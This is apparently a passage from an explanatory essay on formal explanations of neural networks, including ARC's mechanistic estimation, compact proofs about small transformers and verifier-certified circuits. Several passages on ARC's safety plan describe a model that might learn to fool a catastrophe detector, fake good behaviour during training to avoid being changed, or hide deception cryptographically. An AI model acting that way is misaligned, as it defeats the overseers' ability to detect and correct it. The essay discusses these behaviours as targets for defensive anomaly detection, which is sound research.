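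In ARC's notation, M is a network's architecture, θ its weights, and M_θ(x) its output on an input x, which is a string of n random bits. For the safety problem, M_θ includes the catastrophe detector, so its average output is the probability of a catastrophe. The explanation is π. The estimator G_M is a program designed for the architecture, and ε is a tolerance that trades accuracy against time. As a first attempt, ARC proposes that every architecture has an estimator G_M, and every setting of the weights θ has an explanation π not much longer than θ itself, such that for every ε:

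1. G_M finishes in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times;
2. (G_M(θ, π, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var_x[M_θ(x)];
3. G_M is "mechanistic".

E_x is the average over inputs and Var_x is the variance, a measure of how much the output varies from input to input. The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error from sampling with 1/ε² runs. If ε is 0.01, for instance, the estimator has as much time as 10,000 runs take and must be as accurate as sampling with that many runs.

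"Mechanistic" means, loosely, that the estimator deduces its answer from the network's structure. Suppose the explanation π suggests an average output of 0 and contains nothing else of interest, and the estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator has to return 100/2ⁿ (about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ for n = 100). It can count those 100 outputs, but it has no structural reason to expect the same from other inputs. ARC defends this seemingly perverse answer by arguing that if the network really does always output 1, some short explanation of that fact exists, and π should have included it. ARC also points out that the estimator may choose its inputs at random, as long as it doesn't treat them as representative.

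ARC uses an example to show how even such a restricted method might keep up with sampling. By a simple calculation, a circuit with 100 inputs should output TRUE half the time, but it actually does so 49% of the time. Sampling would reveal the gap after about 10,000 runs. If the gap is too large to be chance, something in the circuit must cause it. Different gates may reuse the same inputs. In the formula (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), a calculation that treats the two brackets as unrelated gives 1/16, but the true figure is 1/8 because both brackets contain x₂. An explanation can point this out, and the estimator can then correct the figure without running the circuit. Or perhaps only the first ten inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output TRUE on 49% of their 1,024 settings. The explanation then needs to mention only those ten inputs, and the estimator can get the exact answer by running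 all 1,024 settings, about a tenth of the runs that sampling needed.

If the estimator has time for only 512 of those settings, though, it does only slightly better than sampling. The principle is limited to matching sampling because effectively random behaviour has no structure to exploit. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to far outperform it on trained networks, because they have a great deal of structure. The safety application depends on this expectation, which is reasonable but goes beyond the principle.

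### Why an explanation must not contain the answer

ARC points out a flaw in the first version of the principle. Someone could write the correct average, say 0.49, into π, and an estimator could copy it out. This would be fast and perfectly accurate but would explain nothing. Only the requirement that the estimator be mechanistic might rule this out, and it is the only requirement ARC can't state precisely.

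To fix this, ARC gives the network a second input, a context c. The estimator now has to give the average output over x for a particular c, chosen at random, but π has to work for every choice of c. The accuracy condition becomes

E_c[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

A 100-bit context has far too many possible values for an explanation of roughly the network's size to list the average for each. So π has to capture something about how the network works to do well on contexts nobody chose in advance.

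Each context is in effect a new "what if" question, the kind Kuorikoski and Ylikoski expect a person who understands something to be able to answer. ARC's version replaces the person with a program and specifies numerically how good the answers must be.

However, the condition concerns the average over contexts, so the estimator could still be badly wrong about a few of them. ARC couldn't require accuracy for every context, because a context might encode an arbitrary computer program for the network to run, and π can't contain explanations of every possible program.

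### Explanations that grow during training

According to the principle, a good explanation exists, but that is little help if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a second version, called "train and explain". A training algorithm T starts from a random seed s, which fixes the network's initial weights and the random choices made during training, and produces the finished weights T(s). For every such algorithm there should be an explaining algorithm E that starts from the same seed, takes at most a constant multiple of the training time, and produces the explanation E(s). The accuracy condition stays the same, except that it also averages over seeds. E is meant to follow the training run and add to the explanation whenever T adds structure to the weights. If this took as much computing as the training itself, it would double the total computing, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding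 catastrophe.

ARC also has a cryptographic reason to start during training. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying the finished network would be hopeless. An algorithm that had recorded each structure as it formed would not have to unscramble anything. But the approach requires access to the training run, so someone who has only the finished weights can't use it.

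Following the training also makes some explanations impossible to verify. Suppose T tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output happens to be unusually high. Because E follows the search, it can record that the average is high, but no short argument would confirm this from the weights alone, so the estimator has to rely on the record. ARC accepts this because the accuracy condition already applies to E and the estimator together. It considers a version with verifiable explanations less attractive because the estimator would take longer by a factor of the size of θ, or about a trillion times as long for a network with a trillion weights.

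This is a larger concession than it may seem, because people must then trust the explaining algorithm as well, and they need a separate argument that it works. ARC hopes to provide that argument with a general accuracy guarantee, which people could presumably study even if they could read none of the explanations.

### Using an explanation that nobody has read

The most direct use is the training scheme at the start of this section, which estimates the probability of a catastrophe and then adjusts the model until the estimate is acceptably low. But a sufficiently capable model might learn to fool the catastrophe detector, in which case a low estimate would not show that the model is safe. To address this, ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection, which uses the explanation to check whether an output that looks fine was produced for the usual reason.

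*ARC's Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the idea with a diamond in a vault. An AI model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. In all of its training examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. An algorithm produces an explanation of these predictions, which is that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same from one moment to the next. In a new case, a thief swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames of video. The predicted pictures look the same, but the usual explanation no longer applies, because the image stays constant only because the thief copied the diamond carefully. A program that tested each prediction against the explanation could flag this one, even if no person had read the explanation.

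The general version starts with a function f, which combines the model with some property of its output, and a training set D. For a new input x*, the program asks how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the same mechanisms that make f vary on D, where E[f] is the average of f on that set. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Here an unusual input need not raise an alarm if the model handles it in the normal way, but a perfectly ordinary one will if the model handles it differently.

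ARC hopes the method could also detect a model that behaves well during training only to avoid being changed, then misbehaves after release. The same parts of the model might be active in both cases, but during training its answers vary with its beliefs about the world, and after release they vary with what suits its plans. If the program flagged this change, developers could shut the model down and retrain it on that case. ARC would also use these flags in training, penalising the model whenever the catastrophe detector goes off and whenever it stays off for an unusual reason.

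An alarm of this kind would show that the reason was unusual, but not what it was. Someone would still have to work out whether a thief had got in or something new but harmless had confused the program, and an explanation nobody can read wouldn't help much with that.

All this is still a hope. In June 2026, ARC admitted that nobody had turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone produced serious evidence for one, and said that work on the method was mostly on hold.

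### Does every behaviour have an explanation?

ARC has not defined "mechanistic" either. It says its opinions about which methods qualify are firm enough to guide its research. That may be enough for a small group of colleagues, but without a definition the principle is hard to refute from outside, because critics can't be sure that a proposed counterexample breaks the rules or that a proposed success obeys them. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, recalls in *David Matolcsi's Shortform* that outsiders would ask within minutes what it means for an argument to have explained a behaviour, and what kind of object such an argument is, and that he had no answer.

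A deeper worry is that some behaviours may have no explanation. ARC assumes that whenever a network does something that a simple calculation makes very unlikely, there is some structural reason for it. It calls this the no-coincidence principle. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, the former intern's essay, predicts that any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle will fail. Kurt Gödel showed that some true mathematical statements have no proof within a given system, and a circuit could be built so that its behaviour depends on one of them. Even where a reason exists, finding it may require a secret cryptographic key. The essay therefore predicts that ARC's methods will be of little use against deception that a model hides by cryptographic means. ARC's plan to follow the training run is meant to solve the problem of hidden keys, but it doesn't address the limit Gödel found. That limit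 needn't defeat ARC's approach in practice, since mathematicians have known about it for almost a century and still prove theorems.

The same essay retracts its author's earlier conviction that a single language for both logical proof and statistical guesswork was unworkable. The author held that view on leaving ARC after three months there, but a later conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson changed it. A circuit might always output zero because of a mathematical theorem, or because the output depends on only three input bits and all eight possible cases happen to give zero, which has a probability of 1 in 256. A general way of explaining such behaviour must be able to express both kinds of reason. The author still thinks ARC lacks results exciting enough to show that the approach is productive, and would like it to spend less time on universal questions and more on particular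 systems.

One can also accept all of this and still doubt that independence is the right foundation. A trained network's behavior probably depends on special features of the world and of learning, such as hierarchies and rough symmetries, which researchers have only begun to describe. A theory of when to treat two parts as unrelated may describe these features poorly. In the circuit example, surprise accounting confirmed that the explanation was good, but the explanation came from knowing what to look for.

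### The cost of explaining everything

Even if explanations exist, finding them may take too much computing. ARC was originally optimistic because it reasoned that if an explanation is no larger than the model, searching for it alongside training should take no more computing than the training itself. ARC then found a counterexample in the Game of Life, in which simple rules make the cells of a grid switch on and off. The rules fit into perhaps 200 bits, but a regularity in the grid may depend on how one pattern of 250 cells behaves. ARC responded that if such patterns matter, they must turn up by chance while the game runs, so a search that used no more computing than the game would also find them. This resolves the Game of Life case, but ARC acknowledged that it had neither a strong argument that explanations can always be found with a feasible amount of computing nor a convincing counterexample.

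The most detailed criticism is a sequence of three posts by Matolcsi, which ARC itself recommends to readers. Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, points out that some of a network's behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people wrote it that way in the training text, and an explanation has to accept this as a brute fact. But once brute facts are allowed, it is hard to say which ones to exclude. "The model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" could also be accepted as a brute fact, even if the model were deceptive. Matolcsi also worries that an explanation-finding algorithm with a limited budget might use it all on unimportant details before reaching anything dangerous.

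A researcher who had returned to ARC answered these points in 2026, in a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. ARC now intends to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation and to accept brute facts only about the data. For instance, it should be possible to deduce from a chess model's weights that losing its queen makes it 96.2% less likely to beat a given opponent, and more accurately than by playing out games. ARC would prefer the simplest brute facts that suffice. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model, but the claim that a model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favours simple facts would not accept that claim as a brute fact. The budget problem should also disappear, because the explanation would cover the model's structure as a whole and the estimator would handle unstructured details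 by running for longer. A very specific question might still need some extra explanation.

This draws a clearer line than before, but it also makes the project harder, as the reply concedes, because ARC can no longer set an awkward regularity aside as a brute fact. Much of the plan is also untried. ARC says it doesn't have a single fully understood, non-trivial example of identifying a structure and turning it into advice for an estimator.

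Matolcsi also worries about false alarms, which a colleague at ARC singled out as among the most serious concerns. Suppose a thief sends a drone into the vault, which never happened in training, and the AI knocks it down so that the diamond drops back into place. Nobody has tampered with the cameras, but the diamond is on screen for a reason that no earlier case involved. If a program flagged every such event, people would soon ignore it, but if it let them pass, it might let the replica pass too. The explanation alone doesn't settle how much novelty to allow, so people would have to decide that without being able to read the explanation.

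ARC thinks its work would be useful even if finding explanations proved intractable for some networks. It argues that a formal definition would give interpretability researchers, including those who want explanations that people can read, a precise target and a way to measure how close they had come.

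## Proofs about small trained networks

ARC set proofs aside because they looked hopeless for large networks, but people can write and examine proofs about small enough ones. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which ARC funded, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues turned an explanation they had worked out by hand into a proof of a network's accuracy and measured how much shorter the explanation made the proof.

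### The largest of four numbers

The network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but it has a single layer and about 8,300 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 versions from different random starting points, and the versions got an average of 99.92% of inputs right. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so a computer can try them all.

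A transformer layer uses attention, which means it gives each number in the input a score, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes information from the numbers in those proportions. The researchers examined one trained network with standard techniques and found that a number's score depends almost entirely on its size. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 3.4 times as much as 49 and more than 200,000 times as much as 40. The network then copies the number that gets the most attention to its output. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the value of the last one, although the network produces its answer from that position. Summary statistics for all 151 networks were consistent with this account.

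Anyone can follow this account, but it doesn't guarantee anything, since the copying step might still go wrong for some inputs. Gross and colleagues used it to build proofs with two parts. The first is a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument, written by people, that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular network therefore gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The record of the run is by far the longest part of the proof, so the researchers measured proof length by counting the arithmetic operations in the run.

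The simplest such program tries every input. It needs no understanding of the network and takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion.

A "cubic" proof checks far fewer inputs, and the number of operations it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible values. Suppose the network answers 50 for every input made up of 50s, 20s and a final 7, and for every input made up of 50s, 31s and a final 7. Because attention takes a weighted average, the network must also answer 50 for the input 50, 20, 31, 7. So the program only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers. This takes about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer than trying every input. The guaranteed accuracy drops to 95.3%, partly because the program counts an input as wrong if the network fails on any of the simpler inputs related to it.

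The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking even these inputs one by one. They work out the worst case for each part of the network separately and then combine the results. The worst cases rarely occur together, so the guarantee falls further, to about 70% for the best version. Without one trick for combining the worst cases more carefully, it would be 35%.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
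|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, attention reduced to its main pattern | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| The same, with a cheaper bound on what is left over | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The last column shows the researchers' measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the structure used in the proof is right. Someone who knows nothing about the network needs 64 output scores for each of 2²⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ (about a billion) numbers. The cubic proof treats the network as a few tables with at most 64 × 64 entries each, which leaves about 16,000 numbers.

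Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, a correlation the researchers call suggestive. They also tended to give weaker guarantees, so across all the strategies more understanding went with weaker guarantees. A short description of a network nearly always omits something, and a proof must assume the worst about whatever is omitted. But among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

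Sampling would quickly give an accuracy estimate of 99.9%, but it leaves some inputs untested. The proofs guarantee a minimum accuracy over all inputs, which matters more when there are too many to test. For networks that pick the largest of twenty numbers, testing every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computing used to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof guaranteed 88.4% accuracy for these networks in under two minutes.

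Even here, people have to take some things on trust. The mathematical argument treats weights as exact numbers, but computers round them, and Gross and colleagues left that gap for later work.

### Small errors that multiply

The weakest guarantees in the table come from a problem that gets worse as networks grow. The network computes its attention scores by multiplying four tables of numbers together. One pattern, the preference for larger numbers, accounts for nearly all of the product. When the researchers removed this pattern and a few minor ones, the rest of each table looked like noise. In the network they studied most closely, this noise could shift the gap between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85, which is harmless because the scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7.

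But calculating the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying the four leftover tables, which takes too much computation for a short proof. It takes less computation to measure the size of each table and multiply the sizes. By one common measure, the sizes are a little over 10, 4, 4 and 10. Their product is 1,932, and the resulting bound on the shift is 2,732.

That is nearly 1,500 times the true value and about six times the difference between the scores of 0 and 63. A proof that allows for this much noise can't rule out that the network attends to the smallest number instead of the largest, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is so large because it assumes that each table's errors land where the next table amplifies them most. This doesn't happen in the real network, but nobody has found a short explanation of why.

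Cleverer methods lowered the bound. One gave 5.67, and a version of it that took less computation gave 97. Switching to the second lowered this network's guaranteed accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%. All this happens in a single layer. If each layer could at worst double the error, thirty layers could multiply it by 2³⁰, or about a billion.

Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such noise stays small. If they are right, the noise is also a problem for explanations people can follow. Someone who explains the network by saying it favors larger numbers also assumes, without saying so, that everything else cancels out. That assumption happens to be true, but the explanation doesn't justify it. The researchers suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, as ARC has done.

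### What people contributed

In this experiment, people first studied the network and saw how it worked, then designed proofs around what they had seen. The link between short proofs and understanding therefore doesn't show that a search for short proofs would produce understanding automatically. Gross and colleagues say that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights, although they did confirm smaller facts, such as how little one part of the network depends on the last number in the input.

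An automated search for short proofs might leave out what a person would most like to know. The shorter proofs use the network's main attention pattern as a list of 64 values, one for each possible number. The values rise steadily, so larger numbers get more attention, which is the whole idea behind the network's method. But the proofs never need to mention this, so, as the researchers point out, one can't expect an automated search to report it.

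### Addition and permutations

In later work, the demand for a short proof seems to have led researchers to something new. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add two numbers on a circular scale of 59 values, like the hours on a clock, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had explained most of such a network in terms of waves and angles. But they had checked what its middle layer of neurons does only by trying every input, which doesn't count as an explanation by the standard of compact proofs.

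Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, as in a school exercise on numerical integration. If a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, k sets the frequency of a wave, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, the integral is

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

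with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum, so that answer gets the highest score. Standard mathematics limits the error of such approximations, and Yip and colleagues used it to bound the layer's error without running the network on all 3,481 inputs. They set a low bar, counting any relative error below 100% as meaningful. Still, they had found a reason for the layer's behaviour that a person with some calculus can follow, where previously there had been only a table of results.

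Proofs can also help people choose between explanations they find equally convincing. Two teams had published conflicting accounts of networks that combine permutations. Such a network takes two rearrangements of, say, five objects and outputs the result of doing one after the other. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. They also wrote a program that takes a network and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. This minimum must never exceed the network's true accuracy, even if the explanation is false. An explanation that simply states the right answer therefore can't score well, a loophole that ARC had to close by other means.

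Using their own explanation, Wu and colleagues guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained, three times faster than by trying every input. Using only the earlier explanations, they could get no useful guarantee without trying every input. This doesn't prove them false, since they may be incomplete or someone may find a better way to use them. But people had read both earlier explanations and found them plausible without noticing the gaps.

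In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) therefore recommend compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, whether a person or a machine found it. They compare four interpretability methods against a list of virtues from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy, simplicity and being hard to adjust after the fact, and compact proofs score well. Jaburi also worked on the permutation study, so their assessment isn't entirely independent.

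### Checking a circuit everywhere in a region

In all these studies, people wrote a mathematical argument for one particular kind of network. Neural network verification instead uses general-purpose programs called verifiers. The user gives a verifier a network, a set of allowed inputs and a description of a bad output. The verifier tries to prove that no allowed input produces the bad output, or to find one that does. The allowed inputs are often all the images that differ from a given photograph by at most a tiny amount in each pixel. There are far too many of these images to test one by one, and there are infinitely many in the mathematical model.

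*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) applied this to circuits. Researchers normally test a circuit by switching off the rest of the network, for example by setting its activations to zero, and running what remains on sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead join two copies of the network that share the same input, one running in full and the other running only the circuit. The verifier must then prove that, for every input in the region, the two outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance. To find a circuit, the algorithm starts with the whole network and tries removing one part at a time, making a removal permanent only if the verifier can still prove agreement.

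They tested this on four image networks, where they searched for circuits that held in small regions around three images at a time. The circuits were made up of single neurons in the digit network and of filters, small pattern detectors applied across the whole image, in the other three.

| Network's task | Parts in network | Parts in sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that hold throughout region | Parts in certified circuit | Time to certify |
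|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Steering on a taxiway (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

The sampled circuits took less than half a second to find. Most matched the full network on the images themselves but failed somewhere in the region. The certified circuits always hold and are only slightly larger. Anyone who relies on circuits that pass the usual tests to judge a network's safety could therefore be seriously misled.

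The guarantee covers only part of the network's behavior, however. In the three classification networks, it applies only to the score of the correct label, and the circuit's score may differ from the full network's by up to 2 points for photographs and digits and 5 for traffic signs. The guarantee also holds only within very small regions. When Hadad and colleagues allowed each pixel in the digit images to change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the certified circuit grew from about 16 of the 31 neurons to 29. In another test, they let the rest of the network take any values it could have within the region, instead of setting it to zero. The certified circuits for photographs then contained about 66 of the 72 filters, which simplifies the network very little, and circuits found by ordinary methods were about as large.

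### Is the smallest circuit the easiest to follow?

Researchers generally treat smaller circuits as easier to interpret. Hadad and colleagues cite this as a convention and do not test it on people, but they do show that "smallest" can mean four different things. Their example uses exclusive or, written ⊕, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Anything combined with itself in this way gives 0 and so cancels out. A toy network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts:

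v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0.

The output combines all six with ⊕. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit counts as faithful here if it also always outputs x₂.

- A **quasi-minimal** circuit has at least one part that it can't do without. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} qualifies because removing v₁ breaks it, even though the other four parts contribute nothing.
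- In a **locally minimal** circuit, removing any single part breaks it. This is true of {v₁, v₂, v₃}, but one could remove v₂ and v₃ together without harm.
- A **subset-minimal** circuit stops working whichever parts one removes, singly or together. An example is {v₂, v₄}, which computes x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂.
- A **cardinally minimal** circuit has the fewest parts of any faithful circuit. Here it is {v₁}.

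Stronger kinds of minimality take more computation to establish. A quasi-minimal circuit requires a number of checks that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size, while a locally minimal one may need as many as the square of the size. Finding the smallest circuit by brute force would mean checking every combination of parts, about 5 × 10²¹ for the 72-filter network. Hadad and colleagues found a shortcut for cases where adding parts never breaks a faithful circuit. They look for small groups of parts that break the network when removed together. Any faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each group, which sets a lower limit on its size. In some runs on the digit network, the circuit they had already found matched this limit, so no smaller faithful circuit could exist.

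In the toy network, the smallest circuit, {v₁}, is also the easiest to follow because it just copies x₂. The subset-minimal circuit {v₂, v₄} gives a stranger explanation, in which the network takes in x₁ and then cancels it. Both circuits pass the same faithfulness test, and the full network contains the parts of both. Someone who reads only the smallest circuit learns a simple way to get the output, but not everything the network does to produce it.

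For trained networks, the number of parts is an even poorer measure of how easy an explanation is to follow. The verifier returns a list of filters and a guarantee, but it doesn't explain what any filter detects or why the filters work together. Merry and colleagues would say that this output lacks a readable hypothesis. Nineteen filters that nobody can interpret may be harder to follow than forty with obvious roles. The count also depends on whether researchers treat neurons, filters or whole layers as the parts. Minimality is useful because it removes what a reader doesn't need, but it doesn't make the remaining parts understandable.

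### Guaranteed reasons for one decision

A formal explanation can also concern a single decision and name the inputs behind it. Suppose a model refuses a loan. A sufficient reason is a set of facts about the applicant, such as income and missed payments, that guarantees the refusal whatever the other facts are. In symbols, if x is the applicant's data and S a set of features, S is a sufficient reason when

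f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every possible z,

where the features in S keep their values from x and all the others take theirs from z. The usual aim is to find the smallest such set, on the assumption that a person will find a short list more useful.

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied how hard such sets are to find. They call a model computationally interpretable if a computer can efficiently produce explanations of its decisions. They distinguish this from human understanding, and their results show how much the two can differ.

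A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, and many people consider it the most readable kind of model. Checking a proposed sufficient reason for a tree's decision is easy, but finding the smallest one is NP-complete, which means that no method is efficient in every case unless P = NP. Both tasks are easy for a linear model, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. But when two linear models vote with adjustable weights, finding the smallest sufficient reason becomes intractable, even though a person could read both formulas on one page. Several kinds of explanation stay tractable for ensembles with a small number of trees. Combining neural networks doesn't change the difficulty in this way, because explaining a single network is already hard.

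These results describe the worst case as models grow, so they don't rule out finding an explanation for a particular small model. But they show that a readable model can make decisions that are hard to explain in this formal sense. A sufficient reason may also be too long to read, even when a computer can find it. For example, if a model answers yes when at least 51 of 101 yes-or-no features are "yes", and all 101 are "yes" for an applicant, a sufficient reason for the answer must include at least 51 features.

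One response is to accept any list from which no feature can be dropped, even if a shorter list exists. Such a list is easier to find, but this doesn't help in the example with 101 features, where every such list has 51 entries. Another response is to require only that the decision stay the same for a chosen share of all possible settings of the remaining features, a weaker guarantee that Bassan and colleagues also consider. If 95% is enough, the list in this example needs only 16 features, which a person could plausibly read.

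For a linear model, calculating the exact share for the weaker guarantee is much harder than checking a full guarantee, though sampling gives a good approximation. The share also gives equal weight to every combination of features, including ones that no real applicant would have. The exceptions could also be the cases that matter, as with LIME's simplified formulas.

### How large a network

The digit network that Hadad and colleagues studied has 10,479 weights, but verifiers can handle much larger networks. According to Hadad and colleagues' survey of the field, the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, and its relatives can handle models of about a million weights and routinely certify moderately large image networks, but transformers remain a major challenge. Llama 4 Maverick, a transformer, has about 400,000 times as many weights as those million-weight models. The certificates for image networks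 usually cover only small regions around particular images, whereas Gross and colleagues proved something about every possible input to a much smaller network.

Researchers who want certificates for transformers have so far made narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts with an observation about where a transformer directs its attention on one input, and certifies statements about that attention for a bounded set of similar inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proposes giving a solver a short symbolic description of a circuit. The solver then either confirms that the description matches the circuit exactly on a declared set of inputs or returns a counterexample. A separate method changes the network to fit the explanation, by replacing the circuit's attention mechanism with a symbolic program. *BlockCert* (2025) describes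 a lighter kind of certificate. For each block of a transformer, a file records the data used to extract a simplified version, the error of that version, and cryptographic fingerprints of the weights, so that others can confirm which model the figures refer to.

None of this is a proof about the overall behaviour of a large language model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call compact proofs a gold standard for evaluating explanations, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models, where many features share the same neurons and add to the noise.

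## Estimates computed from a network's weights

ARC's mechanistic estimates lack the guarantee that a proof provides, but ARC hopes they can be applied to larger networks. In 2026 ARC published two tests of such estimates, one on tiny trained networks and the other on much larger networks with random weights.

### Ten weights

The trained networks come from ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 weights each. ARC thinks researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

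The networks ARC has studied longest have to give the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the list one number at a time and keep a running state h, made up of a few neurons. On reading a number x, the network replaces h with

ReLU(Ah + Bx),

where A and B are tables of weights and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, a third table turns the state into a score for each position, and the highest score is the answer. ARC draws the input numbers at random from a bell curve centred on zero.

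For ARC, explaining such a network means deducing its accuracy from its weights. A crude estimate doesn't require the weights, since a network that picks one of ten positions should be right about 10% of the time.

The smallest network ARC describes reads only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it just has to pick the smaller. It has two neurons and ten weights, and it makes about one mistake in 13,000. Let D be the score for the second position minus the score for the first, so that D should be positive when x₁ is the smaller number. One can picture the possible inputs as points on a plane. Because the network uses only ReLU and has no offsets, the plane splits into wedges that meet at the origin, and within each wedge

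D = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

for some fixed a₀ and a₁.

ARC first rescaled the neurons, which doesn't affect the outputs. It then checked the sign of each of the ten weights, and whether each of the four weights in A was larger or smaller than 1 in absolute value. These 14 facts are enough to prove that a₀ and a₁ are positive everywhere and to determine how the six wedges are arranged. In four of the wedges, the network is always right if a particular one of the two coefficients is larger, and ARC confirmed that it is. The other two wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes. In those wedges, the network is perfect only if a₀ and a₁ are equal, and ARC found that they agree to about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

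This slight mismatch tilts the network's dividing line away from the correct one. The inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the share of a full circle that falls between the two lines:

1/(2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1/13,000.

The measured error rate is very close to this estimate. The calculation took a few operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

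The explanation also does well on surprise accounting, ARC's method of scoring explanations in bits. The signs and sizes add 14 bits, the comparisons in four wedges add 4, and the two near-equalities add 11 each. The total is 40 bits, with almost nothing left unexplained. Training plausibly needed about 40 bits of selection to produce a network this accurate, so ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

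A person can also follow the explanation and use it. ARC's researchers used the signs they had found to build a version of the network by hand, with every weight set to +1 or −1. In this version, D is exactly 2(x₀ − x₁) and the network never makes a mistake.

### Good ideas and no estimate

This method checks every wedge, and the number of wedges grows exponentially with the length of the list. For a long list, the checks would require more bits than the weights contain and would take longer than sampling.

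The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's researchers noticed approximate symmetries in it, which let them skip many of the checks. Their estimate was about as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing. A single estimate might be close by luck, so they added noise to the weights and averaged the estimate's error over many altered copies. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure of this than it is for the first network.

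The third network has 16 neurons and 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It has far too many wedges to check, so the researchers looked for neurons with roles a person could recognise and found several. One neuron holds roughly the largest number before the latest one. Another holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. Others combine these values to find the largest number when one particular entry is left out. These "leave-one-out" maxima suit the task because the maximum drops only when the omitted entry was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. Using this idea, the researchers built a 22-neuron network by hand that tracks all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time.

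| Weights | Numbers read | Accuracy | Estimate compared with sampling | Accuracy of handmade version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Much cheaper | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About equal | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No adequate estimate | 99% |

The researchers understand a good deal about the third network by many people's standards, but they have failed by ARC's standard because they couldn't use what they learned to estimate the 95.3% as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. Their account covers five of the 16 neurons, and most of the other 11 have denser connections. Most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in the handmade one. Each description is also approximate, and the errors are larger for the more complicated neurons.

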